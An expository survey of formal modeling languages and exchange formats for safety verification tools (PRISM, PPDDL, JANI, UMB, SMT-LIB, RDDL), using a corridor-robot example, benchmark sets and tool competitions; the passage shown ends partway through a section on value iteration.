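# Incompatible formal modeling languages and the reuse of safety verification tools

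## Models, properties and the formats that carry them

Formal verification uses proof and exhaustive search to establish whether a system can misbehave. An engineer describes the system, states precisely what it must or must not do, and runs a tool that checks the description against those requirements. Separate communities built such tools for hardware, software, randomised protocols, robot planning and physical control, and most of them designed their own languages. In 2017, *JANI*, a proposal for a common format by Budde, Dehnert and colleagues, called this variety of languages, "most of them supported by a single dedicated tool", a major obstacle for newcomers. A method that works well in one field can stay there for years because nobody has written a translator between the languages. People who build AI agents, programs in which a language model picks actions and calls other software,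 face the same obstacle when they try to borrow methods from these fields.

In verification, a "model" is a mathematical description of how a system can behave, not a trained neural network.

### What goes into a verifier and what comes out

A verification tool takes a model of a system and a property, which is a precise statement about the system's behaviour. It returns a verdict and, in the better cases, a witness. A witness is evidence for the verdict that somebody else can check, such as a run of the system that breaks the property.

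The simplest kind of model is a transition system. It has a set of states, a starting state, and a relation that defines which states can follow each state. Labels on the states record the facts of interest, such as "door open". A run through the system produces a trace, the sequence of states it visits. If a state has several possible successors, the model does not specify which one comes next.

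A Markov decision process (MDP) adds actions and chance. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the model checker Storm, defines it as a tuple (S, s₀, Act, P, AP, L). S is a finite set of states, s₀ is the initial state, Act is a finite set of actions, and L labels each state with facts from a set AP. The function P takes a state and an action and returns a probability distribution over next states. P is partial because some actions are unavailable in some states. A policy is a rule that picks an action after every possible history. Once the policy is fixed, only chance remains, so every event has a definite probability. The tutorial's running example is a children's board game about picking fruit before a raven arrives. The full game has around 22,500 states, and Storm computes that the best policy wins with probability 0.6314.

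Properties usually come in temporal logic, a logic for statements about order in time. PRISM's *Property Specification*, part of the manual of another probabilistic model checker, gives the standard operators:

- "always p" (written `G p`) is true of a path if p holds in all its states;
- "eventually p" (`F p`) is true if p holds in some state along the path;
- "p until q" (`p U q`) is true if q holds in some state and p holds in every state before it.

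The operator "since" refers to the past. *Measuring Rule-based LTLf Process Specifications* (2023) defines "p since q" to mean that q held at some point and p has held from that instant on. "The alarm has stayed off since the last inspection" has this form.

These definitions do not say whether a trace ends. Formulas of linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977, describe infinite traces. A variant called LTLf applies the same symbols to finite ones. *Model Checking Strategies from Synthesis Over Finite Traces* (2023) defines "next p" as holding at position i if position i+1 exists and p holds there. The rule for infinite traces is the same without the condition that the position exists. At the last position of a finite trace, "next p" is false for every p, even one that is always true. "Not next p" is therefore true there and "next not p" is false, although the two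 are equivalent over infinite traces, as *Injecting Finiteness to Prove Completeness for Finite Linear Temporal Logic* (2021) points out.

The problem is worse for longer formulas. PRISM's manual explains `G F "send"` ("always eventually send") as meaning that a message is sent infinitely often. On a finite trace, the same formula is true exactly when the last state is a send, because "eventually" must also hold at the last position, where there are no later states. A log with a thousand messages therefore fails if it ends with a clean shutdown, while a log whose only message is in its final line passes.

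The distinction between safety and liveness also turns on finite evidence. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) restates the definitions of Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider. A safety property is one that some finite beginning of a trace can definitely refute, whenever the trace violates it. A liveness property is one that no finite beginning can refute, because every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies it. *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) uses a lift as its example. Safety: the lift arrives at a floor only after a call from that floor. Liveness: every call eventually brings the lift. Somebody watching the lift can catch it arriving uncalled, but no amount of waiting proves that a call will go unanswered forever. (If the trace is finite and complete, an unanswered call at the end *is* a violation, so the finite reading changes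 what a monitor can report.)

Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "p until q" combines the safety property "p holds for as long as q has not yet happened" with the liveness property "q eventually happens". A finite trace can refute the safety property but not the liveness property.

### What model checkers, planners and control engineers want from a model

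Model checking automatically analyses all behaviours of a model. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker rank it above testing and simulation because it includes behaviours that a tester might not think to try. It is typically used to check whether *every* behaviour satisfies a property. In an MDP, this means checking every policy, that is, every way of making the model's open choices. For example, the PRISM property `P<0.01 [ F "error" ]` holds if the probability of reaching an error is below 0.01 under every policy. The user of a model checker therefore assumes that the choices could be made in the way most likely to violate the property.

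In planning, the robot makes the choices, and the user wants good ones. The simplest planning question is whether some path reaches the goal, which PRISM's *Non-probabilistic Properties* writes as `E [ F "goal" ]`. A planner also has to return the path. The planner's model lists actions, each with a precondition that must hold beforehand and an effect on the state. *Model-Based AI planning and Execution Systems for Robotics* (Wertheim and Brafman, 2025) reports that almost all classical planners read models written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which dates from a 1998 competition.

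A control engineer uses differential equations to describe how continuous quantities such as position, speed and temperature change, including under disturbances within known limits. If the controller switches between modes such as driving and braking, engineers often use a hybrid automaton, which gives each mode its own equations. They then check whether any trajectory from a permitted starting point can enter an unsafe region, such as the inside of a wall. Wertheim and Brafman illustrate how such models differ from planning models with a robot whose planner may use a location called "kitchen" while its navigation code needs x and y coordinates.

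### A robot in a corridor

Suppose a robot tries to cross a corridor. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.8, ends in a crash with probability 0.1, and changes nothing with probability 0.1. In the language of PRISM, with s=0 for "at the start", s=1 for "across" and s=2 for "crashed", one command covers it:

```
[cross] s=0 -> 0.8:(s'=1) + 0.1:(s'=2) + 0.1:(s'=0);
```

The part before the arrow is the guard, which fixes when the command applies. The rest lists the possible updates with their probabilities, and a prime marks the new value of a variable. In PPDDL, the probabilistic extension of PDDL, the same behaviour is an action:

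```
(:action cross
  :precondition (at-start)
  :effect (probabilistic
     0.8 (and (across)  (not (at-start)))
     0.1 (and (crashed) (not (at-start)))))
```

Let p be the probability that the robot eventually gets across. After one attempt it is across with probability 0.8, crashed for good with probability 0.1, or back where it began with probability 0.1 and facing the same p as before. So

p = 0.8 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × p,

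which gives 0.9p = 0.8 and p = 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), about 0.889. The attempts that change nothing drop out of the answer. They matter only if somebody limits the number of attempts: one attempt gives 0.8, two give 0.88, three give 0.888.

A PRISM user writes the query `Pmax=? [ F s=1 ]` to get the maximum probability, over all policies, of eventually reaching s=1. A PPDDL user writes `(:goal (across))`, which by default means maximising the probability of reaching the goal. Younes, Littman and colleagues set this default when they introduced PPDDL in *The First Probabilistic Track of the International Planning Competition* (2005).

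So far the robot has had no choice of action. If we add a second action, `wait`, that leaves everything as it is, the best policy still crosses with probability 0.889, and a planner will find it. The worst policy waits forever and crosses with probability 0, so a model checker rejects `P>=0.85 [ F s=1 ]`. Both results are correct, because the planner looks for the best policy, while a lower bound has to hold for every policy. If the only requirement is the safety property "never crash", waiting forever satisfies it with probability 1, so a useful specification normally requires some progress as well.

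A control engineer would find both texts nearly useless and would ask where the 0.1 came from. Her model has a position x and a speed v, with dx/dt = v and dv/dt = u, where u is the acceleration that the controller commands. Suppose an obstacle is 1 metre ahead and the robot can brake at no more than 2 m/s². It needs v²/4 metres to stop from speed v, so it avoids the obstacle if it brakes at once from any speed below 2 m/s. The result is a region of safe positions and speeds, with no probabilities. A translator could not produce this model from the PRISM command, which contains no speeds, distances or brakes. Producing a PRISM model from hers is possible, but somebody has to divide the continuous space into regions and assume a distribution for the disturbances, which is modelling work rather than translation.

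A solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) can settle the braking claim mechanically by searching for a counterexample. *The SMT-LIB Standard* (Barrett, Fontaine and Tinelli, 2026) defines the SMT problem as whether a logical formula can be true given some background theory, such as the theory of real numbers, which fixes what the formula's symbols mean. The result can depend on the theory, since "x is above 3 and below 4" has a solution among the reals but none among the integers. For the robot, the user asks for a speed v with 0 ≤ v < 2 and v²/4 ≥ 1. The solver returns "unsat", meaning that no such speed exists and the claim holds. If the speed limit is raised to 2.5, the solver returns "sat" and can give a counterexample such as v = 2.4. It can also return "unknown". Model checkers and planners use SMT solvers in the same way, by writing "a run of k steps that reaches a bad state"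 or "a plan of k steps that reaches the goal" as one large formula.

### Four ways for two formats to disagree

Although the corridor is about as simple as a model can be, some differences between its PRISM and PPDDL versions take much more work to repair than others.

The obvious difference is syntax, with arrows and plus signs on one side and nested parentheses on the other. A parser can handle this difference, but writing one takes work. Even when Younes and colleagues gave competitors a working parser in C++, they reported that handling the language's rich constructs was the main hurdle for many of them.

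Semantics is harder, because the text can look right and mean something else. The probabilities in the PPDDL action add up to 0.9, and by definition the missing 0.1 means that nothing changes. According to PRISM's *Commands* page, the tool reports an error unless the probabilities sum to one. A translator that copies only the two outcomes therefore produces a visible error. A worse translator might divide both probabilities by 0.9 to make them sum to one. The probability of eventually crossing would still be 0.889, so comparing that result would not reveal the mistake, but the probability of crossing at the first attempt would rise from 0.8 to 0.889. The two languages also differ in how they treat the end of a run. No command applies once the robot has crashed, so PRISM by default adds a loop from that state back to itself, and the trace continues forever. In PPDDL, applying an action whose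 precondition fails is an error, so the run ends there. This difference does not affect "eventually across", but it can affect a formula that contains "next".

The languages also differ in which properties a user can state. A PPDDL goal is a condition on a single state, so it can't directly express "get across, and never enter the side room before the light turns green", which constrains the whole path. A temporal logic can express this directly, and Younes (2003), in *Extending PDDL to model stochastic decision processes*, had already proposed using the model checkers' logics for planning goals. Users can still express many safety properties in PPDDL by adding a state variable that permanently records any violation and requiring it to be false at the end. One of the competition paper's examples has this form, with a goal that requires defusing a bomb in a toilet without leaving the toilet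 clogged. This workaround fails for "visit the charging station infinitely often" because a run ends when it reaches a PPDDL goal.

The last mismatch concerns the evidence that tools return. When a transition system violates a safety property, a single trace is enough to show it. In a probabilistic model, one trace may not be enough. Suppose the robot must crash with probability at most 0.105. The true probability is 1/9, about 0.111, so the requirement fails, but no single trace shows this. A crash at the first attempt has probability 0.1, and the total exceeds the limit only when a crash at the second attempt (0.01) is added. Storm can return a policy with its numerical result, but Volk and colleagues note that this is not implemented for every type of property. The organisers of the 2004 planning competition gave up on collecting plans, because the right action depends on the outcomes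 of earlier random events. Instead, they ran each planner several times on each problem and scored the runs. In the corridor example, an estimate from thirty such runs would typically be within about 0.06 of the true 0.889, which is accurate enough to rank planners but does not prove that a requirement holds.

### Counting translators, and a standard that took hold

The usual argument for a shared format is that it reduces the number of translators needed. Connecting n modelling languages directly to m tools takes up to n × m translators. With a shared format, each language needs one translator into it and each tool needs one out of it, for a total of n + m. Six languages and five tools would therefore need up to 30 direct translators, or 11 with a shared format. Adding a sixth tool would take up to six more direct translators, or one more with the shared format. Budde and colleagues took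 this approach when they used JANI to connect a range of modelling languages to probabilistic model checkers.

Translators are not all equally possible or equally faithful, as the corridor example shows, but the sum treats them as if they were. A shared format without continuous variables is no use to the control engineer, however many tools read it. Each model also now passes through two translations instead of one, and either can introduce a misunderstanding about, say, missing probabilities. The sum measures only the work saved on syntax. It applies to the other mismatches only as far as everyone involved agrees on what the shared text means.

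That agreement came about in SMT solving. Researchers started the SMT-LIB initiative in 2003 to give solvers common input and output languages, rigorous descriptions of the background theories, and a large library of test problems. Barrett and colleagues, who coordinate the initiative, write that the great majority of current solvers accept the format and that the original expectations "have been largely met". They are judging their own project, but the library's size and use support their assessment. Schurr, Bobot and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the SMT-LIB Benchmark Library*, count 495,180 problems in the 2025 release, most of them from real applications, and solver developers have competed on the library since 2005.

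Some unglamorous design choices probably helped SMT-LIB a good deal. The designers chose a Lisp-like syntax mainly because it is simple to parse, and put human readability second. They also let a solver support only part of the language. A "logic" in SMT-LIB pairs a background theory with a restricted class of formulas, such as linear arithmetic without quantifiers, so a research group can build a fast solver for one logic and still take part. A public catalogue defines each theory, largely in ordinary mathematical English, and only the list of symbols is machine-readable. People therefore agree on the semantics largely by reading the same document.

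SMT-LIB only partly standardises the evidence a solver gives for its answers. When a formula is satisfiable, the standard prescribes how the solver should print the satisfying values, and the annual competition, SMT-COMP (2026), has a separate track for validating them. When a formula is unsatisfiable, the solver may print a proof, but the standard leaves the proof's format "solver-specific". This gap matters because "unsat" is the answer that means the engineer's robot is safe. Tool support for SV-LIB, the newest format in software verification, is similarly uneven. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (2026), the SV-COMP competition report, lists three verifiers for the format and only one validator, a program that checks the witnesses other tools return.

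SMT-LIB was also easier to standardize than a format for whole models would have been. A solver receives a formula and checks whether it can be true. Whoever wrote the formula has already settled whether traces end, who makes the nondeterministic choices, and what happens when probabilities sum to only 0.9, so the standard doesn't have to. Budde and colleagues cite SMT-LIB as the analogue of what they wanted for probabilistic model checkers, but a format for those tools has to specify all three.

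## JANI and UMB: shared formats for probabilistic model checkers

The 2017 JANI proposal defines a common format for probabilistic models and a protocol through which one program can run another's analysis. Budde and colleagues wanted to help developers as well as users. A developer who wanted to build on somebody else's algorithm had to either reimplement it, which earns little academic credit, or run the other tool through a command line that changed from version to version.

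### Why earlier standards had stalled

Standard languages for formal models already existed. LOTOS, a language for communicating processes, had even become an ISO standard, but in effect only one toolset, CADP, implemented it. CIF, a more recent language that pooled the features of many specialised ones, had active support only in its own tool. Budde and colleagues blame a combination of three obstacles:

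- The standards were complex, and the work of implementing one had little to do with anybody's research.
- They appeared when established tools already had their own languages. Adding a second parser to a working tool rarely leads to a publication, so developers had little reason to do it.
- Generality conflicts with concision. A language that serves many purposes is a clumsy way to support any particular technique or type of system.

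JANI's designers restricted the format to models with probabilities or timing, because they thought that field was young enough to adopt a standard. Several tools in the field already read the PRISM language or a dialect of it, so the designers based JANI on PRISM's underlying mathematics. In their experience a PRISM parser takes a long time to write, so they expressed the same concepts in JSON rather than create another dialect. JSON is a plain-text format of nested lists and labelled values that nearly every programming language can already read. The core specification fits on five printed pages.

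Although JANI is restricted to one field, it covers twelve types of model, from plain transition systems to stochastic hybrid automata, which combine chance with clocks and differential equations.

### What a JANI file contains

A JANI model is a network of automata that run in parallel. Each automaton has locations, edges between them, and possibly variables. In the slightly simplified notation that the proposal uses for its examples, the robot's attempt to cross the corridor is one edge:

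```
{ "location": "start", "action": "cross",
  "destinations": [
    { "location": "across",  "probability": 0.8 },
    { "location": "crashed", "probability": 0.1 },
    { "location": "start",   "probability": 0.1 } ] }
```

The PRISM version needed a variable s to record where the robot was, because PRISM has variables but no locations. JANI has both, and a tool that works better with one can automatically convert the other into it.

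The proposal's example is a fragment of an MDP with an integer variable i, which ranges from 0 to 7, and two locations, `loc0` and `fail`. The only edge leaving `loc0` has a guard that requires i to be above 0 and below 7. With probability 0.8 the automaton stays in `loc0` and adds 1 to i, and with probability 0.2 it moves to `fail`. Because i starts at 0, the edge can't fire until some other part of the model raises i. If i is set to 1, the automaton must stay in `loc0` six times in a row to bring i to 7, which happens with probability 0.8⁶, about 0.26. Otherwise it ends in `fail`.

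In PRISM, with a Boolean variable in place of the second location, the same edge takes one line:

```
[] !fail & i>0 & i<7 -> 0.8:(i'=i+1) + 0.2:(fail'=true);
```

To read this line, a program needs rules for details such as operator precedence (`>` binds more tightly than `&`) and where each sub-expression ends. JANI stores the guard as a tree instead. The top node is "and", and its two children are comparisons, the left one being `{"op": "<", "left": 0, "right": "i"}`. Any JSON library can load this tree, so the developer doesn't have to write an expression parser. The model checker UPPAAL also uses a standard container, XML, but it stores expressions as strings, so any program that reads the file still has to parse them. The drawback of JANI's approach is that the edge takes about ten lines, which would be tedious to type by hand.

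Anything beyond the core goes into optional features, which a model must list by name, so a tool can check the list and reject a file it can't handle. One feature adds convenience operators such as minimum and maximum, and others add arrays, recursive datatypes such as linked lists, and recursive functions. SMT-LIB's logics serve much the same purpose. Both approaches have the drawback that two tools can support the same format and still have little in common. In 2017 only the Modest Toolset, a collection of tools built around the Modest modelling language, could analyse models with arrays, recursive datatypes or functions. In 2026 its model checker, mcsta, was still the only one that accepted dynamically sized arrays and recursive datatypes.

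### Three automata and one action

Modelling languages also differ in how they handle an action shared by several automata. In some languages, all of these automata must take the action together. In others, one automaton sends and either one other automaton or every automaton that is listening receives.

JANI uses synchronisation vectors to spell the convention out. A vector has one slot per automaton, which names the action that the automaton contributes, and a dash means that it sits this step out. With three automata the conventions look like this:

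- If all three must move together, as in PRISM, the single vector [a, a, a] is enough.
- If exactly one sends and exactly one receives, there are three possible senders and two possible receivers for each. That makes six vectors, such as [send, receive, –] and [–, send, receive].
- If one sends to everybody, there is one vector per sender, so three in all, starting with [send, receive, receive]. The model also marks "receive" as an action that never blocks: an automaton with no matching edge stays where it is, and the sender goes ahead anyway.

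The format is neutral between the conventions. Whoever writes a translator must know which one the source language follows, but can then record it in a form that every reader of the file interprets the same way.

JANI is also more permissive than PRISM about global variables. In PRISM, automata that move together may not assign to a global variable in that step. JANI allows this but treats contradictory assignments as an error in the model. To check whether the extra generality slowed model building, Budde and colleagues had the model checker Storm build four standard models from both formats. The differences were small. One model took 20.2 seconds from JANI and 18.4 from PRISM, and another took 24.1 seconds from JANI and 25.4 from PRISM.

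### A benchmark set and a friendly competition

The designers hoped a common format would make a competition possible, and within two years it did. The field's existing collection, the PRISM Benchmark Suite, had 24 examples, all in the PRISM language. Hartmanns, Klauck and colleagues describe its successor in *The Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set*. The new set opened with 72 models from six modelling languages, including all 24 PRISM examples, ten problems from planning competitions and seven fault trees, which describe how component failures combine into a system failure.

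Every model in the set needs a JANI translation, but the set also keeps the original file and a record of how it was converted. The originals matter because translation loses information. A fault tree, for example, shows directly which component failures lead to which others, and a tool can't easily recover that structure once the tree has been translated into a network of automata. Each entry also has JSON metadata containing a description, a version history, references, the parameters with their permitted ranges, and the properties to check. The metadata also includes suggested parameter values, with the resulting number of states and reference results. The 72 models came with 229 properties and 589 suggested parameter settings. The set also archives the run times of different tools, so that a developer can compare a new algorithm with them without installing the other tools.

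The set supplied every problem for QComp 2019, the first competition among these tools. Hahn, Hartmanns and colleagues (2019), in *The 2019 Comparison of Tools for the Analysis of Quantitative Formal Models*, report that nine tools took part:

| Tool | Approach | Main input languages in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Storm | model checking | PRISM, JANI, fault trees, Petri nets, probabilistic programs |
| PRISM | model checking | PRISM |
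| ePMC | model checking | PRISM, JANI |
| mcsta | model checking | Modest, JANI |
| PRISM-TUMheuristics | model checking on part of the state space | PRISM |
| modes | simulation | Modest, JANI |
| DFTRES | simulation of rare failures | Galileo fault trees, a subset of JANI |
| Modest FRET-π LRTDP | planning | Modest, JANI |
| Probabilistic Fast Downward | planning | PPDDL, limited JANI through a translator |

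JANI was meant to be the competition's standard format, but the organisers could not require it. They ran each tool that lacked JANI support only on problems whose original language it could read. Storm could attempt 96 of the 100 chosen problems, and PRISM 58. Of the 42 that PRISM could not attempt, 20 were Markov automata, which combine free choices with random delays and which PRISM did not support in any language. The other 22 were ruled out by their input language or type of property.

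Each tool had 30 minutes per problem and had to come within 0.1% of the reference result. All four general-purpose model checkers could read 43 of the problems. With default settings, PRISM solved 39 of these, Storm 37, mcsta 31 and ePMC 28. When the developers could choose settings for each problem, Storm solved all 43 and PRISM 41. Participants had nominated the problems themselves, and the organisers cared more about agreeing on formats than about a ranking, so I would not give much weight to differences of one or two problems.

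The organisers computed the reference results with the most trustworthy method available for each problem and invited participants to refute them with any other tool. Only one result was wrong, because of an error in translating the model. That is a good record for translations from six languages, and the error was found only because several independent tools could run the same problem.

These early competitions covered basic models and properties. The 2023 edition turned to harder ones, including temporal-logic properties, games between several players, and models in which the agent sees only part of the state. Its organisers found that tool support for these was still at an early stage, with some mature implementations and many research prototypes.

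### JANI after nine years

JANI is still in use, though among a fairly small group. *An Overview of Modest Models and Tools for Real Stochastic Timed Systems* (Hartmanns, 2022) lists the Modest Toolset, Storm, Momba and several other tools that support it. Momba is a Python library that reads and writes JANI models, lets users build them in code, and passes them to the Modest Toolset and Storm for analysis. It also offers the interface that reinforcement-learning researchers use for training environments, so an agent can train on a model that a model checker can also analyse. The *Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set* website has instructions for converting PRISM files into JANI, and a restricted form of JANI into the planning language PPDDL.

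The protocol seems to have been used much less. It defines 18 types of message. A client program connects to a server, requests a list of its analysis engines, sends a model, receives progress reports and gets the results. The messages travel over a network connection or through the program's standard input and output, and the model inside them can be in any textual language. Competitions needed such a protocol, since Budde and colleagues had named them among the things that unstable command lines made difficult. Yet for QComp 2019 each team submitted a list of command lines for its tool and a script to extract the answer from the tool's output. A likely reason is that a team can write a script for its own tool in an afternoon, while the protocol only becomes useful once many other tools support it.

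*Effective Stochastic Automata Model Checking by Interval Abstraction* (D'Argenio, Hartmanns and Petri, 2026) extended the format to include stochastic automata, in which timers start at random values, count down, and enable an edge when they run out. The simpler timed models assume that every delay follows an exponential distribution, so a component that has run for ten years is no more likely to fail tomorrow than a new one. Stochastic automata can represent the way real components wear out, as well as inspections that happen at roughly fixed intervals.

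The extension to JANI consists of a timer type and a new model type called `sa`. D'Argenio and colleagues justify it on the familiar ground that, without JANI, the developer of a new tool would have to write a parser for Modest or for IOSA, an extension of the PRISM language, and either is a large and tedious job. Their own prototype, however, reads a simple text format of its own instead of JANI, and they added a converter from Modest to that format. This is sensible for a prototype, but the JANI proposal, which shares an author with their paper, criticized the same practice.

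### UMB, a format for models that are already unfolded

Most probabilistic model checkers now work on an explicit list of states. They read a compact description in PRISM or JANI, work out every state the system can reach, and store each transition with its probability in memory. The tools had no good way to pass that list to each other. In March 2024, their developers met at Schloss Dagstuhl to align some of the interfaces, which TU Dresden's *Dagstuhl Research Meeting 24134* (2024) describes as "increasingly diverging" as the tools specialised. The meeting led to the unified Markov binary format (UMB), published in June 2026.

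Before UMB, people often wrote the list of states back into the PRISM language, which is bad at this because it was built for compact descriptions. PRISM can read a compact model with tens of millions of states in seconds, because a few commands with variables cover all of them. When every state needs its own command, the file becomes enormous and the parser has to treat each line as a general expression. In *UMB*, Andriushchenko, Hartmanns and colleagues (2026) generated random models and wrote them out with one command per state. PRISM read a model with 10,000 states in seconds but could not finish one with 100,000 states within an hour.

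The alternatives were text formats, each specific to one tool. PRISM's `.tra` files contain only the transitions. They don't specify the model type, and rewards go in separate files. Storm's `.drn` format is more general but wordier, and both formats are slow for large models.

UMB describes a model in three layers. A state has choices, a choice has branches, and each branch leads to one state. Everything else is an annotation on one of the layers. In an MDP, the annotations are a mark on the initial state, an action name on each choice and a probability on each branch. A Markov chain has exactly one choice per state. A game between several players also records which player controls each state, and a model with uncertain probabilities has an interval on each branch instead of a single probability. Because the annotations are independent, modellers can combine them freely, even into types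 of model that no tool can analyse yet.

On disk, a UMB file is an ordinary tar archive. It contains one readable JSON file, which lists the model's features and the types of its annotations, and a set of binary files that are mostly plain arrays. For the corridor robot with both its actions, number the states 0 (start), 1 (across) and 2 (crashed), and give each of the last two a loop back to itself. The core of the file is then four arrays:

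```
state-to-choices:       0 2 3 4
choice-to-branches:     0 3 4 5 6
branch-to-target:       1 2 0 0 1 2
branch-to-probability:  0.8 0.1 0.1 1 1 1
```

To find what the robot can do at the start, a tool reads entries 0 and 1 of the top array. They are 0 and 2, so state 0 owns the choices from 0 up to but not including 2, namely `cross` and `wait`. For `cross`, which is choice 0, the next array gives 0 and 3, so it owns branches 0, 1 and 2. The last two arrays show that these lead to states 1, 2 and 0 with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Each lookup takes the same time however large the model is, and many tools already store their models this way. The developers of mcsta rebuilt it so that its memory layout matches the file, which lets it map the file straight into memory without converting anything. (They had to add a strict validator, since a malformed file could otherwise become a security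 hole.)

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested UMB on 36 standard benchmark models with PRISM, Storm and mcsta. All three tools loaded a UMB file much faster than they built the same model from PRISM or JANI. This comparison favors UMB somewhat, because a tool must build the state space before saving it, so the time is saved only when the file is reused. The comparison with Storm's text format is fairer, since both files hold the same information. Uncompressed UMB was clearly faster to read and write. Compression slowed writing in both formats and narrowed the gap between them, but UMB was still faster.

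File sizes were about the same, even though the format is binary. The number 0.5 takes three bytes as text but eight as a standard floating-point number, and the designers chose not to store every value as compactly as possible, to keep the files simple to process.

The practical benefit is clearest when two tools have different strengths. For a benchmark that models an attack on Bitcoin, Storm is good at shrinking the model by merging states that behave alike, while mcsta has a suitable algorithm for solving it. Storm built the 11,475 states, merged them into 7,551 and wrote the UMB file in under 3 seconds. Then mcsta read the file and computed the answer in 13 seconds. Storm alone had found no answer when the experimenters stopped it after 2 minutes. This is a single hand-picked example, and the experimenters give no time for mcsta alone, but the handover itself took almost no time.

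To keep the implementations consistent, the developers maintain an "observatory", a software container that they rebuild every night with the latest version of each tool. Its tests have a tool write a model, read it back, then write and read it again. Tests also do this across different tools, and some check that the model's meaning is preserved. During development, these tests exposed many subtle differences between the parsers and exporters. The JANI proposal described nothing comparable, although JANI's schema lets a program check that a file is well formed.

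UMB doesn't support models that contain symbolic expressions, such as conditions on a continuous clock or probabilities given as formulas in an unknown parameter. It can't yet store policies, so a tool can't use it to pass on a strategy it has found. It also can't store properties. A UMB file can mark which states count as "crashed", but the requirement that the robot crash with probability below 0.2 has to be stored separately. In the Bitcoin example, the property was in a second file. For safety work this is the most serious gap, because the two files can become inconsistent.

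UMB also loses the structure that a compact description preserves. Budde and colleagues considered explicit lists for JANI in 2017 but rejected them because the files grow with the number of states and lose structure that some algorithms exploit. UMB can record the values of the original variables for each state, which helps people read the results, but this does not recover the commands that produced the states.

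### Why people still write PRISM

JANI gave the tools a common format, but people kept writing models in the PRISM language, which Andriushchenko and colleagues call a de facto standard. This is partly because JANI's designers expected programs to generate the files. The format represents guards as expression trees, which are hard to write by hand.

The rest of the explanation seems to be that JANI arrived after the tools already had their languages, an obstacle its designers thought they had escaped. By 2019 more than 60 papers had used the PRISM Benchmark Suite. PRISM had extensive documentation, a graphical editor and easy installation, and Hahn and colleagues judged it clearly the most usable of the nine tools. Newcomers who learn from PRISM's manual learn PRISM's language, which gives developers a reason to support it. Once they have written the parser, keeping it takes little work.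 Storm had separate code for reading PRISM and JANI from the start. The developers of PRISM-TUMheuristics avoided writing a parser by reusing PRISM's code as a software library.

Researchers have even used the PRISM language for jobs it does badly. They have written generators that list random models state by state in PRISM or JANI, which leads to the slow parsing described above. Andriushchenko and colleagues suspect that these languages were chosen because they were better known and more widely supported than the explicit formats. The PRISM tool now reads and writes UMB, as do Storm and mcsta, so this use may fade.

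Nobody controls a de facto standard such as the PRISM language, so tools can extend it in different ways. According to Storm's documentation, the tool accepts almost the full PRISM language and extends it to Markov automata. IOSA extends the language differently. A file "in the PRISM language" may therefore open in Storm but fail in PRISM. JANI's designers set out partly to stop such dialects.

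## Model checkers and planners on one set of benchmarks

JANI let probabilistic model checkers exchange models. AI planners had been solving the same kind of MDP for years, with their own languages, algorithms and competitions. In 2020 a group at Saarland University translated problems in both directions and ran both kinds of tool on them. Their results give some indication of how much is lost when tools can't read each other's models.

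### Languages set by competitions

PDDL began as the input format for the 1998 planning competition. The competition's committee, Ghallab, Howe and colleagues, wrote its manual, *PDDL*, and adapted the language from that of an existing planner, UCPOP. A PDDL model has two files. The domain file lists predicates, such as "block b1 is on block b2", and action schemas with parameters, such as picking up any block from any other. The problem file names the actual blocks, the facts that hold at the start and the goal. The same domain file can therefore be used for problems of any size. Before searching for a plan, most planners "ground" the model by writing out a separate copy of each action for every useful choice of objects. With three blocks, a schema for picking up and a schema for stacking become 12 actions.

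The 1998 version of PDDL had no numbers, durations or chance. The 2002 competition added time and numeric resources. For 2004 the organisers added events that happen whatever the planner does, but only at times known in advance. ICAPS, the main planning conference, gives the example of a shop that opens at 9:00 and closes at 20:00. PPDDL, written for the probabilistic part of the same competition, added actions whose outcomes have fixed probabilities. In *PPDDL1.0*, Younes and Littman argued for a common language because PDDL had made it simpler to share problems and possible to compare planners directly.

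In PPDDL, though, change still comes from the agent's actions. Sanner (2018), in *Introduction to Planning Domain Modeling in RDDL*, a tutorial on the language that replaced it, goes through what that leaves out. Six lifts that can each go up, go down or stay put have 3⁶ = 729 joint moves, and a PPDDL author would have to list them. A forest fire is worse. In Sanner's wildfire model, a cell that has fuel and is not yet burning catches fire with probability

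1 / (1 + e^(4.5 − n)),

where n is the number of burning neighbours. That is about 1% with no burning neighbour, 18% with three and 62% with five. Every cell ignites or fails to ignite independently of the others, whatever the firefighters do. PPDDL, by Sanner's account, lets only one independent event affect a given fact. It also has no way to say that the agent sees only part of the state, as when traffic sensors register cars only at the stop line.

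Sanner's own language, RDDL, gives each state variable a formula for its next value, so a single formula with the cell as a parameter covers the whole forest. It allows simultaneous actions, integer and real variables, and partial observation. But Wertheim and Brafman note that it lacks iteration and complex data structures, and as first defined it covered only runs of a fixed length, which the agent could not end early by reaching a goal. The ICAPS (2011) competition page announced the switch to RDDL, and the probabilistic competitions of 2014, 2018 and 2023 kept it.

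Sanner estimates that a competition language sets the direction of research for five or more years. Designing a new domain takes time, so researchers reuse existing ones, and because teams don't always release their code, the competition problems may be the only way to compare planners. Sanner wrote the winning language and so had an interest in the matter, but the same incentives kept model checkers on the PRISM language.

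### One question, two families of algorithms

*Bridging the Gap Between Probabilistic Model Checking and Probabilistic Planning* (Klauck, Steinmetz and colleagues, 2020) compares model checkers and planners on a problem that both can solve, which planning researchers call MaxProb. The task is to find the highest probability, over all policies, of eventually reaching a goal. Model checkers do this routinely, since even elaborate temporal properties usually reduce to computing the probability of reaching some set of states. The study left out RDDL because Klauck and colleagues knew of no RDDL benchmarks or planners for goal probability, so its planning problems come from the PPDDL competitions of 2004 to 2008.

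Model checkers mostly answer the question by value iteration. The tool first builds every state the system can reach. It gives goal states the value 1 and all others 0, then repeatedly replaces each state's value with the best expected value from any available action. For the corridor robot, each update allows for one more attempt at crossing, so the start state's value climbs towards 8/9. The tool stops when no value changes by more than a small threshold, which the study set at one millionth. The corridor example meets this condition at the seventh update.

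The main difficulty is holding all the states in memory. An explicit engine lists them one by one. A symbolic engine stores the transitions and values as decision diagrams, which merge repeated patterns. These diagrams can be far smaller than the list, though they are occasionally far larger.

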